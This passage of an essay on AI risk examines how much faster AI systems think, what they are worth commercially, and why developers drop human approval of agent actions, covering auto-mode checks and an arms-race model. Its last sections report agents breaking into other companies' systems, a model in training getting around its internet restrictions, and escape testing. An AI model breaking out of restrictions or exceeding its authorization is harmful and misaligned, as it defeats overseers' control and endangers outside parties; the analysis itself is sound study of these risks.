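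Reading avoids part of this bottleneck because all of the text already exists. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that a model could in principle read a million tokens in a minute or less, but that it writes only about 100 tokens a second by default. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute 50 hours. A model that read them in one minute would be about 3,000 times as fast. Greenblatt doubted that models of the time took in such a text as a whole. They could find a passage anywhere in it, but he thought they had more trouble combining what they found.

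### Talking speed is not thinking speed

People speak English at about 150 words a minute. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gave the model's output speed as 52.8 tokens a second, or nearly 2,400 words a minute, which is 16 times as fast as speech. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists about 77 tokens a second in its profile *Claude Opus 5*, or 23 times as fast as speech. A fast mode that runs at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed would raise the launch figure to about 40 times the speed of speech.

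These ratios are a poor measure of reasoning speed, partly because people do not think at the speed they talk. Cannell estimates that people think at about 10 tokens a second, three times the rate of speech, which would make Opus 5 only five to eight times as fast. Nobody knows how to count the tokens in a thought that never becomes words, so either baseline for human thought is partly a guess.

The amount of reasoning per token also varies. Current models write out long working before they answer. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of professional work, coding and science, Opus 5 produced 128 million tokens at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* gives 54.3 million for OpenAI's model, which also scored higher. Astra took 208 seconds on average to begin an answer, compared with 23 for Opus 5, yet it finished the index tasks sooner,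 in 19.1 minutes each compared with 25.5.

The fastest models are also not the best at reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 have the highest output speeds, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score highest on intelligence.

The speed-up factor is a better measure because it counts the human work that a system replaces. Suppose an agent takes 25 minutes to do a job that takes a skilled person eight hours. Its speed-up factor is about 19. If half of its attempts fail, it needs two attempts on average, and the factor drops below 10. If a person must also spend an hour checking each attempt, the factor drops below 3.

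In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. Physics doesn't rule that out, but reaching that speed with present designs would require much faster memory or much smaller models that reason equally well.

### Longer hours and many copies

Greenblatt's own estimate combines all four kinds of speed. He was imagining an AI company that has automated its research completely, and he told 80,000 Hours how he would compare its AI researchers with human ones:

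- 5 times faster at any given moment
- 3 times for working around the clock
- 2 times for handing easier subtasks to a smaller, quicker model, which can take over the full context in a way no human assistant can
- 2 times for better coordination between copies

The product is 60, which he rounded down to 50. Only the 5 and the 2 for smaller models speed up a single train of thought, so a person dealing with one of these systems would face a speedup closer to 10. The 3 for longer hours matters over a week but not within an afternoon.

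Greenblatt also estimated that the computing power he expected around 2029 or 2030 could run the equivalent of a million top researchers at human speed. Running each one 50 times faster takes 50 times as much computing power, which reduces the number to 20,000. For comparison, he guessed that OpenAI would have between 2,000 and 5,000 human researchers by then.

Copying is the advantage people are furthest from matching. Training a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Bengio points out that an AI system could copy itself onto every computer it can access and pool what the copies learn. Developers already do something similar when they train one large network on many processors at once.

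Copies help most when a job divides into independent parts. Adding people to a software project often does little to speed it up, because the newcomers have to learn what the others know and then the whole team has to stay informed. Greenblatt thinks AI systems would lose less time this way, because a developer can let one system study the problem and then copy it along with what it has learned. But the copies also have the same misunderstandings. If the original has overlooked a flaw in a proof, a thousand copies will probably overlook it too, while a thousand mathematicians with different training might catch it.

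### From faster thinking to finished work

Even a very fast thinker has to wait for things. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made the corresponding point about running programs on several processors, and his reasoning applies to any project. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

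Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, of which 80 are spent thinking and 20 are spent waiting for deliveries, test results and other people. A machine that thinks 50 times faster would finish the thinking in 1.6 days. The waiting would still take 20 days, so the project would take 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make the project more than 5 times faster.

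| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall speed-up if thinking is 50 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 100 |

The result depends much more on the waiting than on the machine's speed. Going from 50 times faster to 500 times would save the 100-day project less than a day and a half. If 10 of the 20 days of waiting are for human approval, dropping the approvals would save 10 days, which is one reason speed is a problem for supervisors.

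This supports the objection that experiments and other people set the pace. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however quickly somebody designs it. Treaty negotiators have to wait for other governments to respond. The objection seems right for much of medicine, manufacturing and politics. A machine that thought 50 times faster than a person would probably make work in these fields only a few times faster, unless it also found ways to manage with fewer trials or less consultation.

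Physical delays matter much less for work that takes place mostly inside computers. Programmers can often test a change in minutes. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language without waiting for a referee. Traders can test a strategy on past prices and then place orders within milliseconds. Greenblatt names firms such as Jane Street as places where intellectual labor is the bottleneck. These fields have delays of their own, such as customers who take a month to decide what they want. But they include systems that hold a great deal of money and run much infrastructure, so slow laboratories elsewhere offer limited reassurance.

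The possibility premise concerns machines that already reason as well as skilled people, and skilled people often lack time. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and at 50 times the speed that work would take about seven weeks. The objection that speed is worth little without better ideas applies more to weaker minds. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and presumably it wouldn't.

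The objection still has some force, because extra time helps only a thinker that can use it. Wiles could build one year's work on the last. In early 2025 Greenblatt listed learning on the job and keeping track of very long projects among AI systems' weaknesses. A system that loses track of a project after a day's worth of work gains little from having time for 50 days' worth. AI systems can complete much longer tasks now, so this weakness is probably smaller.

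AI research itself is a disputed case. It takes place inside computers, but researchers have to wait for experiments, and the experiments compete for a limited supply of chips. With a fixed list of experiments, Amdahl's formula applies, and thinking 50 times faster would make research 20 times faster only if thinking were about 97 percent of the work. But researchers with more time to think might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which

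progress = (labor)ᵃ × (computing power)¹⁻ᵃ

If *a* is one half, 50 times the labor with the same chips gives about 7 times the progress, and more labor always helps a little.

Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that a model of this kind, with his preferred constants and adjustments for the number and quality of the AI researchers, predicted progress in algorithms about 50 times faster than at present. He thought that was too high and settled on about 20, perhaps lower, but called the exercise wild speculation. To improve the estimate, he would like a company such as Google to give some of its research teams far less computing power than others and measure how much they slow down.

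## What such systems would be worth

The value premise is about private value, which is what a builder or buyer gains after costs. It differs from social value, which is what everyone gains minus any harm, including harm to people who had no part in the decision.

Private and social value can differ greatly. A program that writes convincing fraudulent emails might earn a gang $1 million and cost its victims $5 million. A trading firm that reacts to news a millisecond before its rivals mostly takes profits that they would otherwise have made. Other inventions benefit the public much more than their makers. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that U.S. innovators captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the rest went to consumers.

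The basic argument requires only private value, because private value gives someone a motive to build the machines. The premise holds if some company, investor or government expects to gain enough to pay for development. It would still hold if AI barely raised measured productivity or made most people worse off. The expectation can also be wrong, since investors who misjudge the gains will still have paid for the machines to be built.

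### One percent of the world's wages

What employers already pay people gives a sense of the possible scale. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, at market exchange rates. Labor's share of output was 52.6 percent in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities*. As Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains, this share includes employers' social contributions and the labor income of the self-employed, as well as wages. If the share stays the same in 2026, then

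world labor income ≈ $126.3 trillion × 0.526 ≈ $66.4 trillion

and 1 percent of it is about $660 billion. The result is rough, partly because a world average depends on how statisticians weight rich and poor countries.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about 1.1 percent of the world's labor income, although some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

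The comparison makes the investment look safer than it is. An employer has little reason to switch to a machine that costs as much as the worker, and the AI company has to pay for electricity and other running costs. Suppose the company charges half the wage it replaces and keeps half of that after running costs. Taking over 1 percent of the world's paid work would leave about $166 billion a year. To support $725 billion of investment every year, AI systems would have to take over about 4.4 percent of that work.

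Present systems earn far less than that, but 4.4 percent seems modest for machines that match skilled people at all mental work. Such machines could also do work that nobody pays for today because it would take people too long, such as checking every line of a hospital's billing records each night.

Competition is a more serious problem for the builders. If several companies sold equally good machines, prices would fall toward running costs, and most of the gain would go to customers. The premise would still hold, because it covers value to users as well as builders, but builders who foresaw this might decide not to invest. A government that wanted such a machine for its army or intelligence service could build one without expecting any revenue.

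### What customers pay now

Anthropic's accounts are the strongest evidence of demand, because the company had to publish them when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company reported about $17 billion for the third quarter.

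AI companies more often quote a run rate, or annualized revenue, which is roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. A run rate can mislead if the month was unusual, but Anthropic's is consistent with its accounts. Fortune (2026) put the run rate at $47 billion in May, and the third-quarter growth figure implies that second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, or $46 billion a year.

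The figures for OpenAI are less reliable because it has not published accounts. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from late September, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), OpenAI told investors that month that the figure was about $50 billion. The lower figure fits better with the third-quarter revenue of $10 billion reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also relied on an unnamed source. Ten billion dollars a quarter is $40 billion a year, and sales were rising quickly, so an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of the quarter is plausible.

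Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats a report, again from an unnamed source, that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. If so, it lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue.

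Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 came from a rise in the company's valuation rather than from running the business. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge on financial instruments that investors can convert into shares, and this charge grew as the valuation rose.

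The bigger risk is how much Anthropic has promised to spend. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its commitments at $441 billion. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion over the next decade, which includes deals whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much computing capacity suppliers deliver. Either sum is many times the company's current annual revenue, so Anthropic is betting on continued growth.

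Customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. Curiosity is hard to credit as the reason, since these customers had already tried the product. But their spending reflects what they expect to gain, and they could be mistaken.

### Whether the buyers gain anything

In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. These are the accounts of managers, who may not know what caused a change in profit. A company can also benefit from AI without earning more, for example if its rivals use AI too and they all have to cut prices.

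Programming provides better evidence because software records what each developer does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before accepting it.

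The average rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. In their preferred estimate, AI accounts for an increase of 1.46 times. The developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so their keenness could explain part of this increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

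By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool. If a developer costs $12,000 a month (an illustrative assumption), the tool pays for itself once it makes the developer about 7 percent more productive. Even the stricter estimates of the productivity gain exceed 7 percent, if more pull requests mean more useful software.

Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that is a crude measure of quality. Review has become a bottleneck, which gives companies a reason to remove human approval.

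Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between activity and results. In their data, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but finished releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Amdahl's formula would predict something like this, because writing code is only part of producing software that people want. A 30 percent increase in releases would still be valuable to a company whose new releases sell.

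Neither study randomly assigned developers to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

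That mistake matters for private value, because people will pay for a tool they wrongly believe is helping them. But the trial was small, and the tools dated from early 2025. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). The ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 percent less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many developers refused to submit tasks they did not want to do without AI. This probably removed the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the true benefit was larger.

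Outside programming, the evidence from complete jobs is weaker. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and game design. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human judges found that a reasonable client would accept the best agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5 percent of projects. Those agents are more than a year old and predate the models with the highest scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, so the result is a baseline rather than a measure of current systems. It does show that a company could have sold billions of dollars' worth of AI in 2025 even though its systems could hardly ever do a freelancer's whole job.

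### Small gains and explosive growth

Economists disagree enormously about what AI will do to whole economies. Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that over ten years it would raise total factor productivity in the United States, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent. His method is to multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them:

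- AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks.
- Using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
- It would save about 27 percent of labor costs on these tasks, or about 14.4 percent of their total costs.

The product, 0.046 × 0.144, is about 0.0066. He thought even this was too high, because the early studies behind the 27 percent figure covered tasks that were easy to learn.

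In an economy of about $30 trillion, 0.66 percent is roughly $200 billion a year. That is a small change in national productivity but a lot of money for a handful of companies, so someone can agree with Acemoglu and still accept the value premise. But it would be a poor return on $725 billion of investment a year, especially if most of the gain went to customers.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or around 30 percent a year. At that rate it would double in less than three years. Their main reason is that an economy can build more machines much faster than it can raise more workers. In a standard model,

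output = technology × (capital)⁰·⁴ × (labor)⁰·⁶

If the workforce stays the same, doubling capital raises output by only 32 percent, so growth from investment alone has diminishing returns. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, the economy can double both capital and labor, which doubles output. Some of the additional machines can do research and improve the technology, so output more than doubles and the next doubling takes less time.

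Acemoglu assumes that AI will profitably take over 4.6 percent of tasks in a decade, while in the explosive model, it can take over nearly all of them. He also leaves out large effects on scientific research because he doesn't expect them within ten years, whereas faster research helps accelerate growth in the explosive model. A third disagreement is about bottlenecks. If people remain essential for even a few tasks, or if energy, land or regulation limits how quickly anyone can build machines, those limits will hold back the rest of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine such objections and found explosive growth plausible, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

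Acemoglu forecast the effects of the AI he expected over the following decade. The value premise is about machines that reason as well as skilled people, which is closer to what Erdil and Besiroglu assume. His estimate is therefore weak evidence against the premise, even if it proves accurate.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) shows how much the private and social value of AI could differ under rapid growth. It ranks tasks by the computing power needed to automate them. Wages can keep rising if some human tasks always remain too demanding for machines. But if there is a limit to how demanding human tasks get, machines eventually do all of them, and wages collapse while output keeps growing. The owners of the machines would then become very rich, and most workers would be worse off unless the gains were shared.

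Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. They point out that a new method must first become a useful product, and then people must learn to use it and organizations must adapt to it. Factories that replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, when owners redesigned the buildings, gave each machine its own motor, and arranged the floor around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous, as in medicine, because people there rightly demand evidence of safety.

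McKinsey's flat profit figures fit this account, and so does the slow improvement at the company He and colleagues studied, which took ten months to reach its target under unusually favorable conditions. Anthropic's growth fits less well, since a fourteenfold rise in revenue in one year indicates that at least some customers are adopting quickly. Slow adoption would threaten the builders' profits more than the machines' eventual value, because a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars can't wait forty years for its customers to reorganize.

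### What would count against the premise

The failure of a single AI company or another decade of ordinary economic growth would prove little about what capable AI systems would be worth. Even a crash in AI investment might not settle the question. Many investors in British railways lost heavily in the late 1840s, and telecommunications companies went bankrupt after 2000, but the tracks and cables remained and later owners made good use of them.

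A crash is a real possibility. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide selloff in technology shares as investors began to doubt that spending on data centers would pay off quickly. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) lists a repricing in financial markets among the main risks to the world economy. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in the two months to the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its projections. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but if revenue stayed flat for two years, that would be evidence against the premise that capable systems are valuable, particularly if the models kept improving and customers did not want more of them.

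A lasting collapse in investment would be stronger evidence. If private funding dried up for a decade, no government replaced it, and customers canceled their subscriptions once prices covered the full cost, the people with the best information would apparently have concluded that better systems weren't worth building. A voluntary pause would not be the same kind of evidence, since a company that gives up revenue for safety may still think the product is valuable.

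The premise would also be false if machines could match skilled people only at a higher price. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and a machine needs $2,000 of computing to do the same work, hardly anyone will buy the machine's work unless they need the answer urgently. Developers have reason to worry about this, because their models often reason better with more computing power. But Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later, so for now its customers pay considerably more than the computing costs.

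## Why developers and buyers want systems that act on their own

If capable systems are valuable, people have a reason to build them. But the premise that they are dangerous applies only to systems that act without a person approving each step. If customers could get nearly all the value from systems that only answer questions, hardly anyone would run systems that act on their own.

### Degrees of independence

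A system that only answers questions leaves every action to people. For example, a navigation app shows a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent that proposes actions and waits for a yes or no has slightly more independence. In March 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it wrote any file or ran any command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

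A user can approve a plan and let the agent carry it out, approve only the risky steps, or watch and interrupt when something looks wrong. A second program can check each action in the user's place. Some agents work overnight, and people see only the result in the morning. All of these systems count as independent, but some are still overseen, because a person may be able to see a mistake and stop it in time without approving each step.

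Independence and ability are different properties. A mediocre email assistant that sends replies without anyone reading them first is more independent than an excellent chess program that only displays its moves.

### What approval costs

Suppose an agent's attempt at a job costs $5 in computing, a person charges $40 to check the result, and half the attempts succeed. Each checked attempt costs $45, and a success takes two attempts on average, so a success costs an average of $90 with checks and $10 without them.

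The $10 leaves something out, because a company that doesn't check will use the failures too. Here there is one failure for every success, so if an undetected failure costs the company *L*, the real cost per success is $10 + *L*. Checking pays only if *L* is more than $80. More generally, if a check costs *h*, finds every failure, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, checking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *h*

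The cost of computing drops out, since the company needs the same number of attempts either way. With a $40 check, the threshold rises quickly as the system improves:

| Attempts that succeed | Checking pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | $80 |
| 90% | $400 |
| 99% | $4,000 |
| 99.9% | $40,000 |

If the person checking notices only half of the failures, all of these thresholds double.

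A company that drops its checks at 99 percent may be making a sensible decision if it bears the whole loss from any failure. But suppose a check costs $40, and each failure costs the company $100 and people outside it $300. A company that counts only its own losses stops checking once fewer than 40 percent of attempts fail, even though checking is worthwhile overall until the failure rate falls to 10 percent. Between those two rates, the company skips checks that are worth more than they cost. At a failure rate of 25 percent, for example, a check prevents $100 of expected harm, but only $25 of that would have fallen on the company.

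### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool and an agent both work out which action would best serve some purpose, but the tool only displays that action, while the agent carries it out. In most software, programmers can separate working out an action from carrying it out, so they could build the tool without the agent.

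The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons why this arrangement would not last. One is economic. People want driving directions only so they can get somewhere. By Amdahl's law, if a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person's approval, speeding up the rest of its work can at most double its overall speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, opponents increasingly won by exploiting the human's mistakes, including misclicks.

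Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking. Learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem. A system that learns to make these choices well should outperform one that follows a fixed procedure. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by taking no action except to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, as long as it can learn when acting doesn't help.

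The economic reason is more important here. Many of the choices in the second argument are internal to the program, such as which page to reread, and making them doesn't give it the power to send email. A developer could get much of the benefit and still require approval for every outside action. *Tools want to become agents* describes a less obvious way for a system to become independent. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, the answer may be to let the tool act, because it is the most effective resource its owner has.

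In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed dividing work among separate AI services instead of giving it to a single general agent. Each service would have a bounded task and budget, deliver a result and stop. One might design a part, another test the design, and a third look for cheaper materials. Drexler argued that together these services could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services, without any one system pursuing a goal over the long term.

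Drexler doesn't claim that this removes the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". The same post argues that anyone who can build safe general AI could probably build a misaligned agent by the same methods, though it says the same is true of every approach to safety. If a person passes work from one service to the next, that person becomes the bottleneck, and if a program decides which service to call, the program is an agent. Bounded services would still limit the damage, because each one needs only the permissions for its own task.

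In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and several co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" without any agency, which would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals in the world. They would train it toward an objective that doesn't depend on its real-world effects. They might also ask it only about hypothetical situations, to reduce the risk that its answers influence the real one. They think it could speed up scientific research, guard against harmful actions by agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

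Customers who used a Scientist AI as a research assistant would still have to pay people to carry out its recommendations. Using it as a guard would change the economics more, although it means accepting that other people will build agents. If an automated check works and costs 5 cents instead of $40, then for an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time, checking saves money on average whenever a failure would cost more than $5.

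### How much independence users grant

The best figures on how people use agents come from Anthropic, which sells them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. So at least some of them were watching the agent instead of approving every step.

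The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Their length didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so the increase probably came partly from users' growing trust as well as from better systems.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 percent on the most complex ones. This is a concern if mistakes are also hardest to spot in complex tasks. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and could not see whether customers reviewed the work later.

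By the summer, approving the agent's actions had become a formality for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests and that a quarter of sessions began with the requests switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention when there is something to decide.

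On August 14 Anthropic made independent operation, rather than step-by-step approval, the default for most individual and small-team plans. A program now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. This mode had become the normal setting less than five months after its launch.

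The company's reason, given in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), is that human approval becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25 percent more pull requests, though keen users may have adopted it first. The programmer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make anyone safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about auto mode.

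These figures cover one company's products, and about half of the actions by other companies' agents were in software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake. They don't show that hospitals or banks would hand over control as readily.

### Racing against a rival

Competition gives developers another reason to accept risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a small mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

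A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad to the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Who takes the risks depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, its safety level is

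*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut the most corners, because a strong team will probably win without doing so. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, and its safety level is

*s* = Δ / *e*

again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could profitably overtake it by being less careful. When capabilities are public, then, the risk comes from a leader with a rival close behind.

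If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the level μ/(*en*), up to 1. For teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher μ means that ability counts for more and corner-cutting for less. Reducing enmity (*e*) greatly lowers the risk. In the first row, halving *e* cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero when no team knows any team's capability.

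The real industry is probably closest to the case where each company knows roughly where the others stand, because companies advertise their models' test scores. Leads are also short. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

But the model has only one race with one winner, and it treats safety only as a disadvantage. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objects that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. That seems right for agents in particular, since few customers want one that ignores its instructions.

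### What pushes the other way

Liability could correct the mismatch between private and total harm. If the company in the earlier example had to compensate outsiders for their $300, it would keep checking until the failure rate reached 10 percent. But the victims have to find out which system harmed them and prove it, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. So liability should work better against ordinary accidents than against very large ones.

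Even a company that bears its own losses may prefer speed. In 2012 faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a trading firm that put many people between its programs and the market could not compete. He grants that regulation and the fear of extreme losses may slow the adoption of agents.

Customers who want reliability have some influence over developers. When Anthropic made automated checking the default for individuals and small teams, it left the feature optional for large organizations at first so that their administrators could review it. Reputation probably restrains developers less. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that came to light between July and September 2026, so a customer worried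 by one of these companies had no obviously safer alternative among them.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the race model behaves similarly when capabilities are public, since it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

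Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work a few months later. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It restarted that run on August 28. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

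OpenAI stopped again on September 20, this time suspending all training of its most capable models, after a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause the company had teams of agents try to escape from its systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed on October 1 without internet access.

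Sales went on as usual during those 11 days. OpenAI's list of releases shows that it introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29.

OpenAI also canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its best model at the time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". That flaw makes the product worse for customers as well as dangerous to outsiders, so OpenAI may have acted as much for its customers as out of concern for everyone else. It released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

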